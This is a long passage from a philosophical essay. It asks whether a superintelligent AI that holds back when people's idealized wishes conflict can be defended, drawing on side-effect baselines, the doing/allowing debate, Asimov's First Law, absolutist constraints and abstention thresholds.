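Even so, there is a good argument for leaving the world alone. When someone puts a robot into a house, people have already put the furniture where they want it and taken care not to break the vases, so nearly any large random change would make the house worse. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) explains that inaction is an appealing baseline because the starting state already reflects what people want, so action is more likely to ruin it than inaction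 is.

The argument fits an AI that abstains because it cannot tell what people want. Such an AI can know that people who cared about the result put a great deal of effort into a city, a language or a legal system, without extrapolating anyone's wishes. By leaving these alone, it respects wishes it could not have worked out for itself.

Shah and colleagues went further and tried to recover those wishes. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. The robot simulates how Alice would have behaved if she cared about various things, and works out which preferences would make the room's present state most likely. Formally, it looks for the reward parameters θ that maximise p(s₀ | θ), where s₀ is the present state. If Alice did not care about vases, she would probably have walked through this one by now, so the robot concludes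 that she does care and walks around it.

This evidence does not always favour inaction. In another test, a toy train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. There were two batteries at the beginning and only one is left, so Alice has apparently been keeping the train going. The researchers told the robot only to go to the door. Agents penalised for causing change treated replacing the battery as a side effect and let the train stop, while the robot that reasoned about Alice's past fetched the battery. In a third test, the robot had no stated task, but it saw apples in a basket near some apple trees and picked more. The penalised agents picked none.

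So the state of the world can show that people want something to continue, and that thing may continue only if somebody acts. An AI that found a half-finished vaccination campaign would be in much the same position as the robot with the battery, because keeping things as they are would mean continuing the vaccinations.

### When the world changes by itself

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline assumes something about the world. The starting-state baseline assumes things were already well arranged when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes the processes then under way were leading somewhere good. The stepwise baseline assumes other people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. None of these assumptions is safe in general, and they are least safe when something dangerous is already under way.

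If an AI is judged against the starting state, even the moving hands of a clock count as a change. In Shah and colleagues' version of the train example, an agent that had to keep everything as it found it immediately broke the train to stop it moving. An AI that tried to keep the world as it was on the day it was switched on would have to stop children from growing up. The inaction baseline correctly allows clocks to run and children to grow up, but under it an epidemic also counts as a process that was going on anyway.

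With Shah's method, the robot left the train alone, although Krakovna and colleagues had predicted that the method would also interfere in a changing world because it starts from the state in which the robot finds things. The method gave no weight to the train's position because no wish of Alice's was needed to explain it. But this is only one toy example, and the robot had a complete and correct model of how its world worked. An AI that did not know why a river was rising could not tell whether people had wanted it to rise.

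The method also has limits that better models would not remove. It learns only about things that Alice could have affected. When the researchers put the vase far from any path she would have taken, the robot gave it almost no weight and broke it. The state of the world is evidence of people's wishes only where they had the power to act on them. Everyone grows old, but this is not evidence that people want to, since nobody has ever been able to choose otherwise.

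The Alice example involves only one person. When people's wishes conflict, the state of the world may reflect only the wishes of those who won. An AI that arrived in the American South in 1800 would have seen that people had put enormous effort into keeping others enslaved, but it could not have inferred from this that the enslaved people wanted it. Abolishing slavery would have counted as a very large deviation on any of the three baselines. This seriously weakens the argument, because an AI that holds back when wishes conflict defaults to the present arrangement in exactly the cases where people have fought over it. Extrapolated wishes may also differ from the wishes that shaped the world, as in Arbital's example of the ancient Greeks.

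The argument therefore supports caution about things that people have built, can change and mostly agree on, but it gives much less support to standing by while a disease spreads.

### "No worse off than before"

Yudkowsky's claim that the programmers can always say "No" and leave humanity "no worse off than before" implicitly relies on a baseline. He applies the claim only to the time before launch. He also presents stopping as each programmer's individual right, including the right to halt work already begun. The programmers could have that right even if using it left people worse off.

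The claim is strongest before launch. Suppose that the AI has never left a sealed computer and that nobody outside the project has used its discoveries. If the programmers stop, other people's lives go on much as they would have if the project had never existed, which is the inaction baseline. This baseline differs from people's situation on the day the project began. Yudkowsky expected the work to take years, and in that time people will have fallen ill and died, and other AI projects will have advanced.

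Even on the inaction baseline, the claim depends on how the programmers ran the project. Its published results could have helped careless developers. It could have attracted researchers who would otherwise have built something more modest and more useful. Governments could have put off their own plans because they expected it to succeed. The programmers cannot reverse these effects by erasing the AI.

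If an AI withdraws after people have come to rely on it, the earlier world doesn't return, because people have adapted to the AI. Suppose a severe flood kills one in every hundred people on the plain. Before the AI took over the barriers, such a flood would have killed 10 of the 1,000 residents. If the AI stops working now, the same flood would kill 500 of the 50,000. Most of these residents moved there because the barriers worked, so they are worse off than if nobody had ever built the AI. The engineers who used to run the river have probably retired as well.

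If the programmers let an AI do useful work during the years of testing, people could come to rely on it well before launch. If it then suspended itself over a muddle about one subject, as Yudkowsky's rules for a young AI allow, services unrelated to that subject would stop too.

After launch, people would almost certainly come to rely on CEV. Yudkowsky wanted its background rules to be few and simple enough for people to learn, so that they could understand and predict their world. People who can predict a rule will plan their lives around it. If one of the rules were that nobody dies of infection, hospitals would close their infectious disease wards and drug companies would stop making antibiotics. If the AI then dropped the rule overnight because wishes about it no longer cohered, it would kill people who would have been safe in a world that had never had an AI.

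Since Yudkowsky meant CEV to be temporary, a "breathing space to grow up", the AI or whatever replaced it would eventually have to withdraw. It could do this safely by giving notice, training people to take over and handing back one task at a time. But a gradual handover is a long series of actions, and idealized human wishes could disagree about each one. The ethics of acts and omissions deals with whether a sudden withdrawal would count as causing any resulting deaths or as no longer preventing them.

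**When a rival project is close.** Suppose the programmers decide not to launch their AI, and a less careful project will launch its own next month. If the programmers did nothing to speed up the rival's launch, humanity may be no worse off than if they had never started their project. But it may be much worse off than it was the day before they started, when no rival launch was near, and much worse off than if they had launched.

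Yudkowsky thought that careless developers were already on course to destroy the world, and he expected this to get easier every year as computers improved. If he was right, the programmers could not return people to safety by saying no, because people were not safe before. The loss from saying no depends on how close a rival is to building its own AI and how bad that AI would be. If the rival's AI would kill everyone, even a badly flawed launch could be better than stopping.

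## Is allowing harm less wrong than causing it, even for a very powerful agent?

Most people think pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull them out. The doing/allowing distinction is the view that causing a harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent an equal harm. An AI that abstains when extrapolated wishes conflict might let an epidemic run its course. If the distinction applies to that AI, the AI has a defence that it would lack if it had started the epidemic. If not, it needs another defence for abstaining.

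Humans also rely on this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, without it nobody could object to bombing innocent civilians when that would reduce total deaths in a war. People would also have to consider it an outrage that they fail to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles. Consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, think causing harm is no worse than allowing it, but almost all their opponents disagree.

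### Foot's judge and Rachels's bathtub

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two choices. A judge can stop a riot that will kill five innocent people, but only by framing an innocent man and having him killed. The driver of a runaway trolley can steer it into one man or let it run over five. Foot thought that the judge must not kill the man but that the driver may turn the trolley. The judge is choosing between killing one person and letting five die, while the driver will kill somebody either way.

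Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander who could divert the trolley. The bystander kills nobody by standing still, yet most people still think he may turn it, so the distinction between killing and letting die cannot settle every case alone. Frances Kamm defends the distinction with a case in which five people are on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, it would not matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, yet it seems clear that he must not.

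In 1975, James Rachels argued against the distinction between causing and allowing harm with two matched cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones. Since the cases differ only in that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die, Rachels concluded that this difference has no moral importance in itself.

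Critics have challenged Rachels's argument. Scott Hill points out that Smith never had the option of merely letting the boy die. He imagines a third man who finds the boy drowning and kills him anyway, and thinks this man is worse than Smith or Jones. Kamm thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the boy back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan rejects the distinction himself, but thinks the argument fails because it assumes that moral factors add up like numbers, so that a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none anywhere. A factor could matter a great deal in some contexts and not at all in others.

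Warren Quinn's answer is the most useful here. He says that causing harm takes more to justify than allowing it, but that this doesn't imply an unjustified killing is always worse than an unjustified letting die. He compares this with privacy. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglar's.

A superintelligence could often save people as easily as Jones could have saved the boy. Unlike Jones, the AI doesn't want anyone to die, and it has a reason to hold back, which is that people's wishes conflict. On Quinn's view, whether it may hold back depends on how good that reason is. The reason may be good enough to justify withholding a small benefit, but it would have to be extraordinarily good to justify letting a billion people die.

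### Does withdrawing protection cause harm?

If the AI that runs the flood barriers stopped closing them, would it be killing the residents or letting them drown? The answer depends on where the line between doing and allowing falls, which is not the same as the line between moving and keeping still. Foot observed that an actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, someone who phones to cancel a payment to a starving child has acted, but seems only to have let the child die.

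Some philosophers compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Alan Donagan's version imagines that the agent left events alone at the crucial moment, and asks whether the harm would still have come about. This is close to the stepwise inaction baseline. Such tests go wrong in ways that should worry anyone who hopes to program the distinction with a baseline:

- Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his spendthrift younger brother, who starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. The test implies that the king killed him, but he only let him die.
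- Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test implies that Franz merely allowed the death, but he plainly killed the man.

Kagan also considers comparing what an agent does with anything else it could have done. This erases the distinction between causing and allowing harm, because someone who watches a swimmer drown could have saved her. A baseline can therefore measure how much difference an AI makes without showing whether it caused or allowed a harm.

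Foot looks instead at the agent's part in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent can start the sequence, keep it going, remove an obstacle that would have stopped it, or fail to put one in its way. She counts the first two as doing harm and the others as allowing it. Her critics object most to her counting the removal of an obstacle as allowing harm. Suppose a man leaps from a burning building, a firefighter sets up a net, and the man's enemy takes the net away. Most people would say the enemy killed him.

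Jeff McMahan, who devised the net example, thinks an agent that withdraws protection merely allows the harm if the agent provided the protection and it either needs the agent's continued effort or has not yet begun to work. By this test, an AI that built the flood barriers and has to close them in every flood would merely be letting the residents drown by stopping. If it had built a permanent levee and broke it open as the water rose, it would be killing them. If the town built the barriers and handed the AI the controls, stopping would look more like killing, because the AI did not provide all of the protection.

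Philosophers disagree about whether removing an obstacle to harm counts as doing harm or allowing it. Quinn and Bennett always count it as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless always counts it as allowing harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it in between, and think that people should give up more to avoid removing an obstacle than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid causing it.

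The AI's motive may also matter. Quinn imagines that you are on a train heading for someone tied to the track. You could stop it, but you let it run because you want to reach your destination. He thinks you kill the person, since the train is serving your purpose. If you had some other reason and would not have minded somebody else stopping the train, you would only have let the person die. By this reasoning, an AI that left the barriers open because it wanted the water for its own power station would kill anyone who drowned. If it left them open only because people disagreed, and let anyone else close them, it would be letting those people die.

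People settled on the plain because the barriers worked, so the AI's past conduct also matters. Jason Hanna discusses a poisoner who has put a lethal dose in someone's teapot and can still warn him. If she has to choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must warn him, although people should normally save the larger number. But she may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Letting your own earlier act kill someone therefore seems worse than merely letting them die, but less bad than killing them now. Unlike the poisoner, the AI helped the residents. But it also helped to put them in danger, so it owes them more than it would owe strangers who had always lived on a flood plain.

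### What rescue costs the rescuer

One reason to judge people less harshly for allowing harm than for causing it is that rescuing others can take their money, time or lives. So many people also need help that anyone who had to save them all would have no time for anything else. Bennett thinks these burdens explain most of the appeal of the distinction between causing and allowing harm. He holds that when killing and letting die are equally hard to avoid, and everything else is equal, neither is worse.

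A superintelligence would have almost none of the personal sacrifice that can excuse people for allowing harm. If it could design a vaccine in an afternoon, it would give up almost nothing by doing so. It would have no children to feed and no private life for helping others to disrupt, and its makers would have built it to help. Even if it turned out to have interests of its own, they would have to be enormously important to outweigh preventing a plague.

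A rescue may still leave other people worse off. If the AI has limited factories or raw materials, stopping one disaster could leave less for stopping another. That is a reason to choose carefully between rescues, but it doesn't justify declining all of them.

### People's claims not to be interfered with

Quinn defends the distinction by arguing that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. He has a say only if his claim not to be harmed can override the greater needs of others. People's wishes often clash, and some must take precedence. If Susan wants to marry Paul but he doesn't want to marry her, morality can't grant both wishes.

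Howard-Snyder objected that other rankings of rights would also settle such clashes. For example, we could put rights concerning the upper half of the body ahead of rights concerning the lower half. Fiona Woollard has tried to show why Quinn's ranking is less arbitrary. She argues that your body and belongings are yours only if other people may not intrude on them by harming you and are not entitled to demand their use whenever they need them. She concludes that morality forbids people to cause harm and often permits them to allow it.

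The two halves of this argument apply differently to a superintelligence. The prohibition on causing harm protects possible victims, who need protection from a very powerful machine at least as much as from their neighbours. Kamm makes a similar point about self-driving cars, arguing that a machine can violate a person's moral status just as a human can. But the permission to allow harm protects the agent's ownership of its own body and belongings, and an AI that people built to serve humankind has no obvious claim to keep its processors for itself. The argument therefore limits what the AI may do to people but does not give it permission to let harm happen.

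The limit matters because preventing harm may mean coercing people. To stop an epidemic, the AI might have to confine millions of healthy people, each of whom has a claim against being confined. But it could publish the recipe for a cheap cure without interfering with anyone, since people could refuse the cure. Stopping someone who is about to release a virus requires coercion, but that person has no claim to be left free to kill.

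Quinn's argument also bears on which disagreements should make an AI hold back. The minority that opposes a treatment for ageing has a wish about what other people do with their own bodies, much as Susan's wish is about Paul. If the AI prevented people from developing the treatment, it would be interfering with them for the sake of the objectors. The objectors can fairly reply that they have to live in the resulting society too. But someone who takes Quinn's argument seriously would give this wish less weight than the objectors' wishes about their own bodies.

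### Whose doing is it?

People also seem to be responsible for what they start in a way that they aren't for everything they fail to stop. Samuel Scheffler argues that nobody could follow moral rules without some version of this attitude, because holding yourself to a rule means regarding your own conduct as your special responsibility. If we saw people only as means to the best outcome, blame would make sense only as a way of improving results.

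Critics find this attitude self-regarding. Ingmar Persson asks why anyone should be especially concerned about their own violations of rights, rather than everybody's, and detects "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". Bennett thinks it is a muddle to treat something you could have prevented as something you had nothing to do with. Even if a death would have happened had you never existed, you did exist and had a choice, and the death is partly a result of what you chose.

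It is unclear whether the difference between causing and allowing harm could matter to a machine. Kamm suggests that reasons resting on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine without subjective experience. Scheffler's argument is about beings who hold themselves and one another responsible, and nobody knows whether an AI would be one of them. It would look absurd for an AI to let a city die to avoid causing harm itself.

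Who brings about an outcome may matter more to the people the AI would help than to the AI. If an AI settled every quarrel, people would not have achieved peace themselves. This is one reason to limit the AI to emergency first aid, as Yudkowsky hoped. It is a good reason to let people make their own mistakes in politics or art, but a poor reason to withhold help in an epidemic, because people who die lose any chance to act for themselves.

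### Is a superintelligence like a government?

Some legal scholars deny that the distinction between causing and allowing harm applies to states, which have great power and relatively little to lose by using it. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) asked what would follow if each execution prevented about 18 murders, as one study had estimated. They acknowledged that other researchers disputed the evidence, but asked opponents of the death penalty to set aside their doubts and consider the moral question. They argued that if the estimate were right, a government that refused to execute murderers would in effect be condemning many innocent people to death.

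Sunstein and Vermeule reject the objection that an execution is an act while refusing to execute is only an omission. They argue that a government always has some policy on murder. If officials must choose between package A, which contains various prison sentences, and package B, which adds the death penalty, then leaving an old law that adopted A in place is as much a choice as replacing it with B. They also imagine an absolute monarch who defines murder, sets the punishments and fixes the limits of self-defence, but claims a private person's freedom not to get involved when her subjects kill one another. They find her claim incoherent because her own rules helped to determine how many people would be killed.

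They then consider why the distinction might make sense for individuals. People who cause harm may show worse character than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would restrict everyone's liberty. And a legal system could hardly trace the consequences of everything people fail to do. These reasons lose their force for officials, who can't complain that their liberty suffers when citizens ask for protection from rape or domestic violence.

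Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special moral duties, but denies that a murder they failed to deter is equivalent to an execution. An execution is a purposeful killing and, in her view, also an unjustified punishment. *Killing in Good Conscience*, in the *New Criminal Law Review*, objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify other injustices by the state.

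Both sides may be partly right. A government that let a famine run its course could not excuse itself by saying it had merely done nothing, and it could have sent food without killing anyone. It may still be wrong for that government to kill a few people to save more. Sunstein and Vermeule have a much better case against excusing inaction than for the killing.

An AI without political authority starts in a different position. It has written no laws, and nobody has given it a duty to protect people, so it resembles a very strong stranger more than a monarch. That could change if the AI put Yudkowsky's background rules into effect, because it would then be setting the terms on which everyone lived, as the monarch does. It might also stop other groups from building superintelligences, if people coherently wanted that. If it then abstained during a plague, people could no longer turn to another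 AI for a cure. Sunstein and Vermeule note that an omission commonly counts as an act when the party responsible created the dangerous conditions.

The AI's lack of authority is also a reason for it not to intervene. Health officials may have the legal right to quarantine a city, but a stranger who blocked the roads would be committing a crime. Under CEV, humankind's agreement is supposed to give the AI something like the authority it otherwise lacks, so the AI has no such authority where people's idealized wishes conflict. This lack of authority seems a better defence of abstention than the claim that omissions are innocent. But it applies only to measures that need authority, such as quarantines and confiscations. It doesn't justify withholding a cure, because nobody needs authority to publish one.

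### The paralysis argument

Someone who wanted to keep the distinction could tell the AI never to cause harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that such a rule, taken seriously, would forbid almost everything.

They begin with a drive to the supermarket. It slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person will drive, delay other people and perhaps have children. Some people will eventually die in crashes that would not have happened if you had stayed at home, while others will escape crashes that would have happened. Over the centuries, you could cause and prevent thousands or even millions of deaths.

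MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday actions, such as going to the supermarket for milk, to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low result saves a life, a high result kills someone, and you get $1 for rolling. On ordinary non-consequentialist views, you should not roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing someone. If, for illustration, a death you cause counts twice as much as a life you save, an action that eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 would score 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. Adding the value of the $1 or the milk hardly changes that total.

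If you stay at home, people will die in other crashes, but you will merely have allowed those deaths. Going out would also save some lives, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this doesn't count in its favour, because we have no extra reason to do good ourselves rather than let it happen. If you can save one person with a vial of medicine or let somebody else save five with it, you should obviously hand over the vial. So the harms favour staying at home, the benefits don't favour going out, and you should do as little as possible. They think this conclusion is absurd and take it as evidence that something is wrong with the standard view.

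MacAskill and Mogensen reject the objection that unforeseeable effects don't count, arguing that there is no sensible probability below which a risk stops mattering. You might press a button that had a small chance of killing one person if it brought a modest benefit, but you should reconsider if you learn that it has the same small chance of killing a million.

A better objection is that the drive treats everyone fairly. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, it is no more likely to harm any particular person than to help them, so nobody has grounds to complain. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian when that is necessary to save more patients. Everyone in the community might be safer with this ambulance, yet it seems wrong to buy it. The example damages the objection less than they suppose, because the ambulance kills a particular person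 it could have avoided, and nobody does that by driving to buy milk.

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, also replies by appealing to the risks that people face beforehand. If the constraint concerns only conduct that raises somebody's risk, it allows ordinary activities. But this reply works better for a shopper, who has no idea whom the drive to the store will affect, than for a superintelligence. An AI might be able to foresee that a new railway would make people safer in one town and less safe in another. The further ahead it could see, the less often it could claim that the risks were the same for everybody.

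Keeping still would not always be innocent either. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss Bennett's example in which an earthquake throws one person on top of another. If the person on top stays still, the one underneath suffocates, and that seems much closer to killing than to letting die. An AI that already ran hospitals and flood barriers could be in the same position toward a great many people.

MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that you can avoid complete passivity by devoting your life to improving the very long-term future. The great good you hope to do then reaches as far as the harms you can't foresee. For a superintelligence, this would mean trying to steer the whole course of history. Neither complete passivity nor constant steering resembles CEV's mixture of action and abstention. Anyone who defends abstention by appealing to the distinction between causing and allowing harm therefore needs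 a limit like Unruh's on which harms count.

### A robot that may let people come to harm

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the First Law forbids robots to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". In his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists at a research station work with radiation that is safe for them in small doses, but the rays ruin the robots that keep rushing in to rescue them. So the manufacturer quietly supplies a few robots whose First Law forbids only injuring humans.

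The robot psychologist Susan Calvin warns that one of these robots could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch it. Letting go would not break the law, since the robot could still prevent any injury. But once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, and the man would be hurt without the robot doing anything more.

Foot would say that the robot killed the man, because it started the sequence that crushed him. The loophole exists only if the robot judges each moment without regard to what it did earlier. An abstaining AI could make the same mistake without any malice. It might begin a project that people coherently wanted, such as draining a lake above a town, and find halfway through that their wishes about finishing it conflict. If it stopped with the dam half dismantled, the town could be in greater danger than before. A rule of abstention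 therefore has to require the AI to make its own unfinished work safe, even if people disagree about how.

Asimov's complete law also has a fault. The scientists had accepted the risk, but the robots pulled them out anyway. An AI that could never allow harm would have to stop people from climbing mountains. Quinn's view handles this better, because a person's say over their own body includes the right to put it in danger. An AI could have a duty to prevent harm that people haven't accepted and still leave the climbers alone.

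### Absolute constraints

The best argument for sharply distinguishing causing harm from allowing it may have little to do with morality. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems to treat certain acts as forbidden, however much good they might do. The main reason is that the AI's goals may be wrong. If an AI concludes that it ought to kill millions of innocent people, either we would really want it to, or the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't pursue what we want.

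Suppose the prior probability that we want such a killing is one in a million, and the prior probability of a fault that would make the AI want it anyway is one in a hundred. If the AI wants to kill, the odds are then about 10,000 to 1 that it is faulty. A constraint would stop it in either case, and we would almost never regret that. Barrington thinks constraints could also keep an AI from replacing humankind with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently, and could give it a duty not to interfere with its off switch.

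Barrington models this by giving each act two scores, one for duties and one for the value of its results. The AI compares duty scores first and uses value only to break ties. Applied strictly, this would forbid any act with the slightest chance of killing someone, including driving, so he rounds the expected duty score. If it were rounded to the nearest whole death, a 1% risk of killing one person would come to 0.01 and count as zero, while a 1% risk of killing a billion would come to 10 million and remain decisive.

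He uses a revolver to illustrate an odd result of this rounding. Ronnie is aiming at Amber, and one of the gun's 100 chambers is loaded. If that chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many others will die if he doesn't pull it. If any other chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody is in danger. If a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero, Ronnie should pull the trigger. But if he knew which chamber was next, he should not pull it, whichever it was. Barrington considers this rational for an agent with absolute duties. The example suggests that a more knowledgeable AI would be constrained more often, and might save more lives if it avoided finding out whom it would kill.

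The paralysis argument is also a problem for him. If the AI has to count every remote death that its actions lead to, the total for any important act will not round to zero. His constraints work only if they cover a narrower class of harms, and he admits that designers would have to specify them precisely. Otherwise, an AI forbidden to kill could make people so miserable that they killed themselves.

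Barrington's own reasoning suggests that designers should be wary of making the duty to prevent catastrophes absolute too. An AI that thought it had to take over every laboratory in the world to prevent a plague would quite probably be mistaken, and an absolute duty to rescue would push it to do so anyway. Prohibitions are also easier to obey together, because an AI can usually comply with all of them by stopping, provided that stopping is safe, whereas two duties to rescue may require it to be in two places at once.

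But none of this justifies abstaining whenever wishes conflict. Barrington's constraints rule out particular means, such as killing, and leave the AI free to use any others. If people disagreed about a plague, a constrained AI could still develop a vaccine and offer it to everyone, while an AI under a rule of abstention might not be allowed to.

### The people who install it

Even if an AI is permitted to allow harm, its designers can't claim that they merely allowed it. They chose the rule of abstention, trained the AI to follow it and switched the AI on. MacAskill and Mogensen's ambulance example shows that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour even when nobody makes a decision at the moment of the accident. The townspeople who buy the ambulance know what it will do, and designers who install a rule of abstention know that it could let people die.

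Whether these designers would be causing the deaths or allowing them depends on what they replaced. Suppose a company makes a robot that rescues swimmers except when people disagree about whether it should. If the company puts the robot on a beach that has never had a lifeguard and someone drowns, the company has provided too little protection, but it has not killed anyone. If the robot first drives away volunteer lifeguards who would have dived in, the company has removed protection that other people provided, which counts as doing harm by McMahan's test. The designers of a superintelligence would be in the same position if their AI blocked rival projects, or if hospitals closed because everyone expected the AI to cure them.

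If somebody else would have launched a worse AI, that could justify the designers' decision to launch theirs, but it would not make them bystanders, any more than Hans's readiness to take over makes Franz one. Like Sunstein and Vermeule's officials, designers who launch have to choose some package, even if, like Yudkowsky, they want to avoid imposing their own opinions on humankind. Whether they tell the AI to act or to hold back, they set a rule for disagreements. Unlike a government, though, they have the option of building nothing.

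Writing about driverless cars, Woollard argued that how the distinction between causing and allowing harm applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on conventions that people have yet to establish. People's claims against interference would probably give designers a good reason to deny their AI the power to confine people or seize their property when wishes conflict. It is much harder to see how designers could justify to the sick an AI that withheld a cure because other people disapproved of the cure.

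## How much does abstaining cost?

Even if nobody could blame an AI for abstaining, abstaining would still have a downside, which designers can weigh against the danger of acting. Suppose an epidemic is spreading and the AI has designed a vaccine that passes from person to person like a cold. Nobody could refuse or recall it, so people's extrapolated wishes about releasing it conflict. The AI is also unsure whether the vaccine is safe.

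### When acting is better than abstaining

Count the results in thousands of lives, compared with a world that has neither the epidemic nor the vaccine.

- If the AI releases the vaccine and it works, it ends the epidemic and also protects people from some related diseases. This has probability q and saves G lives.
- If the AI releases the vaccine and it mutates into something dangerous, it kills L people. This has probability 1 − q.
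- If the AI abstains, the epidemic kills A people.

On average, acting is worth qG − (1 − q)L, and abstaining is worth −A. Acting is therefore better when

qG − (1 − q)L > −A

which rearranges to

q > (L − A) / (G + L)

Suppose G is 10 and L is 100. The table shows how sure the AI should be that the vaccine will work before releasing it.

| Cost of abstaining (A) | Acting is better if q exceeds |
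|---|---|
| 0 (the epidemic dies out by itself) | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.45 |
| 75 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0 |

An AI that is 70% sure of its vaccine should hold it back if the epidemic is harmless and release it if the epidemic will kill 50,000 people. In the last row, the epidemic is as deadly as the worst vaccine, so releasing the vaccine can't be worse than abstaining. The case for abstaining by default therefore depends on A being small.

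A designer can set A to zero, on the grounds that abstaining is "doing nothing", if the other numbers change too. With an epidemic that kills 50,000, a successful vaccine is 60 better than abstaining and a failed one is 50 worse. The threshold is then 50/110, or 0.45, as before. The choice of baseline affects what counts as doing nothing, but it doesn't affect the threshold if the designer uses the same one throughout. Setting A to zero while leaving G at 10 and L at 100 mistakenly doubles the confidence the AI needs.

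### Putting a price on not answering

Computer scientists face the same trade-off when they write programs that sort things into categories, such as labeling X-rays healthy or diseased. Some of these programs have a reject option, which lets them decline to answer and leave the case to a doctor. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) traces the idea to Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970.

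In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining. Chow's rule is to answer only if the most likely category has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the program answers only if it is more than 80% sure. Chow's rule is the epidemic formula with G = 0, L = 1 and A = c. More generally, according to *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), the best policy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering is at least c.

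The option to decline is useless if the penalty for using it is too low or too high. With no penalty, the program gains nothing by answering. With two categories and a penalty of 0.5 or more, it gains nothing by declining, because one category always has a probability of at least one half. The CEV texts set no penalty for abstaining, so an AI that weighed its options this way would hold back from almost everything.

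The penalty for abstaining can also differ between cases, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A designer could make it tiny for pizza toppings and very large for a pathogen. If nobody knows the penalty, the designer can instead limit the share of cases in which the program may abstain. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes such a limit, but it suits X-rays better than a superintelligence, which could abstain on one matter in a million and still let most of humankind die.

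According to the same work, Chow's rule is optimal only if the program knows the probabilities exactly, which is impossible in practice. Errors in the probabilities matter most near the threshold. Suppose an AI thinks its vaccine is 95% likely to work, but the true probability is 85%. If the epidemic is harmless, the AI will release the vaccine when it should have held it back. If the epidemic will kill 50,000 people, releasing the vaccine is right at either probability.

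A program with a reject option can pass a case to a doctor, and c is mostly the price of the doctor's time. If a superintelligence abstains, the people left with the problem may be unable to solve it.

The other difference concerns why the AI abstains. Chow's rule deals with uncertainty, so it fits spread, where the AI can't predict what people would want. It fits disagreement less well. Someone who fears a society without ageing would count a successful treatment as a loss, so G would be negative for that person, and no value of q would make acting worthwhile. The formula can't settle this dispute, but each side can still use it to work out how much is lost, by its own standards, when the AI abstains. The two sides may agree about some of those losses, such as the number of people who die while they disagree.

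### Deaths that continue

The most certain cost of abstaining is the harm that is already happening. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 620 million over ten years of abstention.

Only some of these deaths count toward A, because the AI could not save everybody and would still cure malaria if wishes conflicted only about ageing. But Bostrom notes that most people who die now die of age-related and other medical problems, so abstaining on ageing alone could account for a large share of the total. A cure would also take time to reach people, so the first months of abstention would add fewer deaths than the daily figure suggests.

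Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence with risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it might also kill everyone at once, with probability x. It increases life expectancy if

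(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold formula gives the same result. Compared with never launching, success gains 1,360 years and failure loses 40, so the launch needs a probability of success above 40/1,400, or about 3%. If treatment added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

These numbers are startling, and they depend on Bostrom counting only people who are alive now. His simplest model also treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. He says himself that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, and his later models allow for this and favour somewhat more caution. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The statistician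 Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In the model, abstention is worst for people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Younger and healthier people can wait longer. Extrapolated wishes about timing could therefore conflict simply because people will die at different times, and if the AI abstained because of that conflict, those who could wait would get the delay they wanted.

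### Catastrophes that could happen anyway

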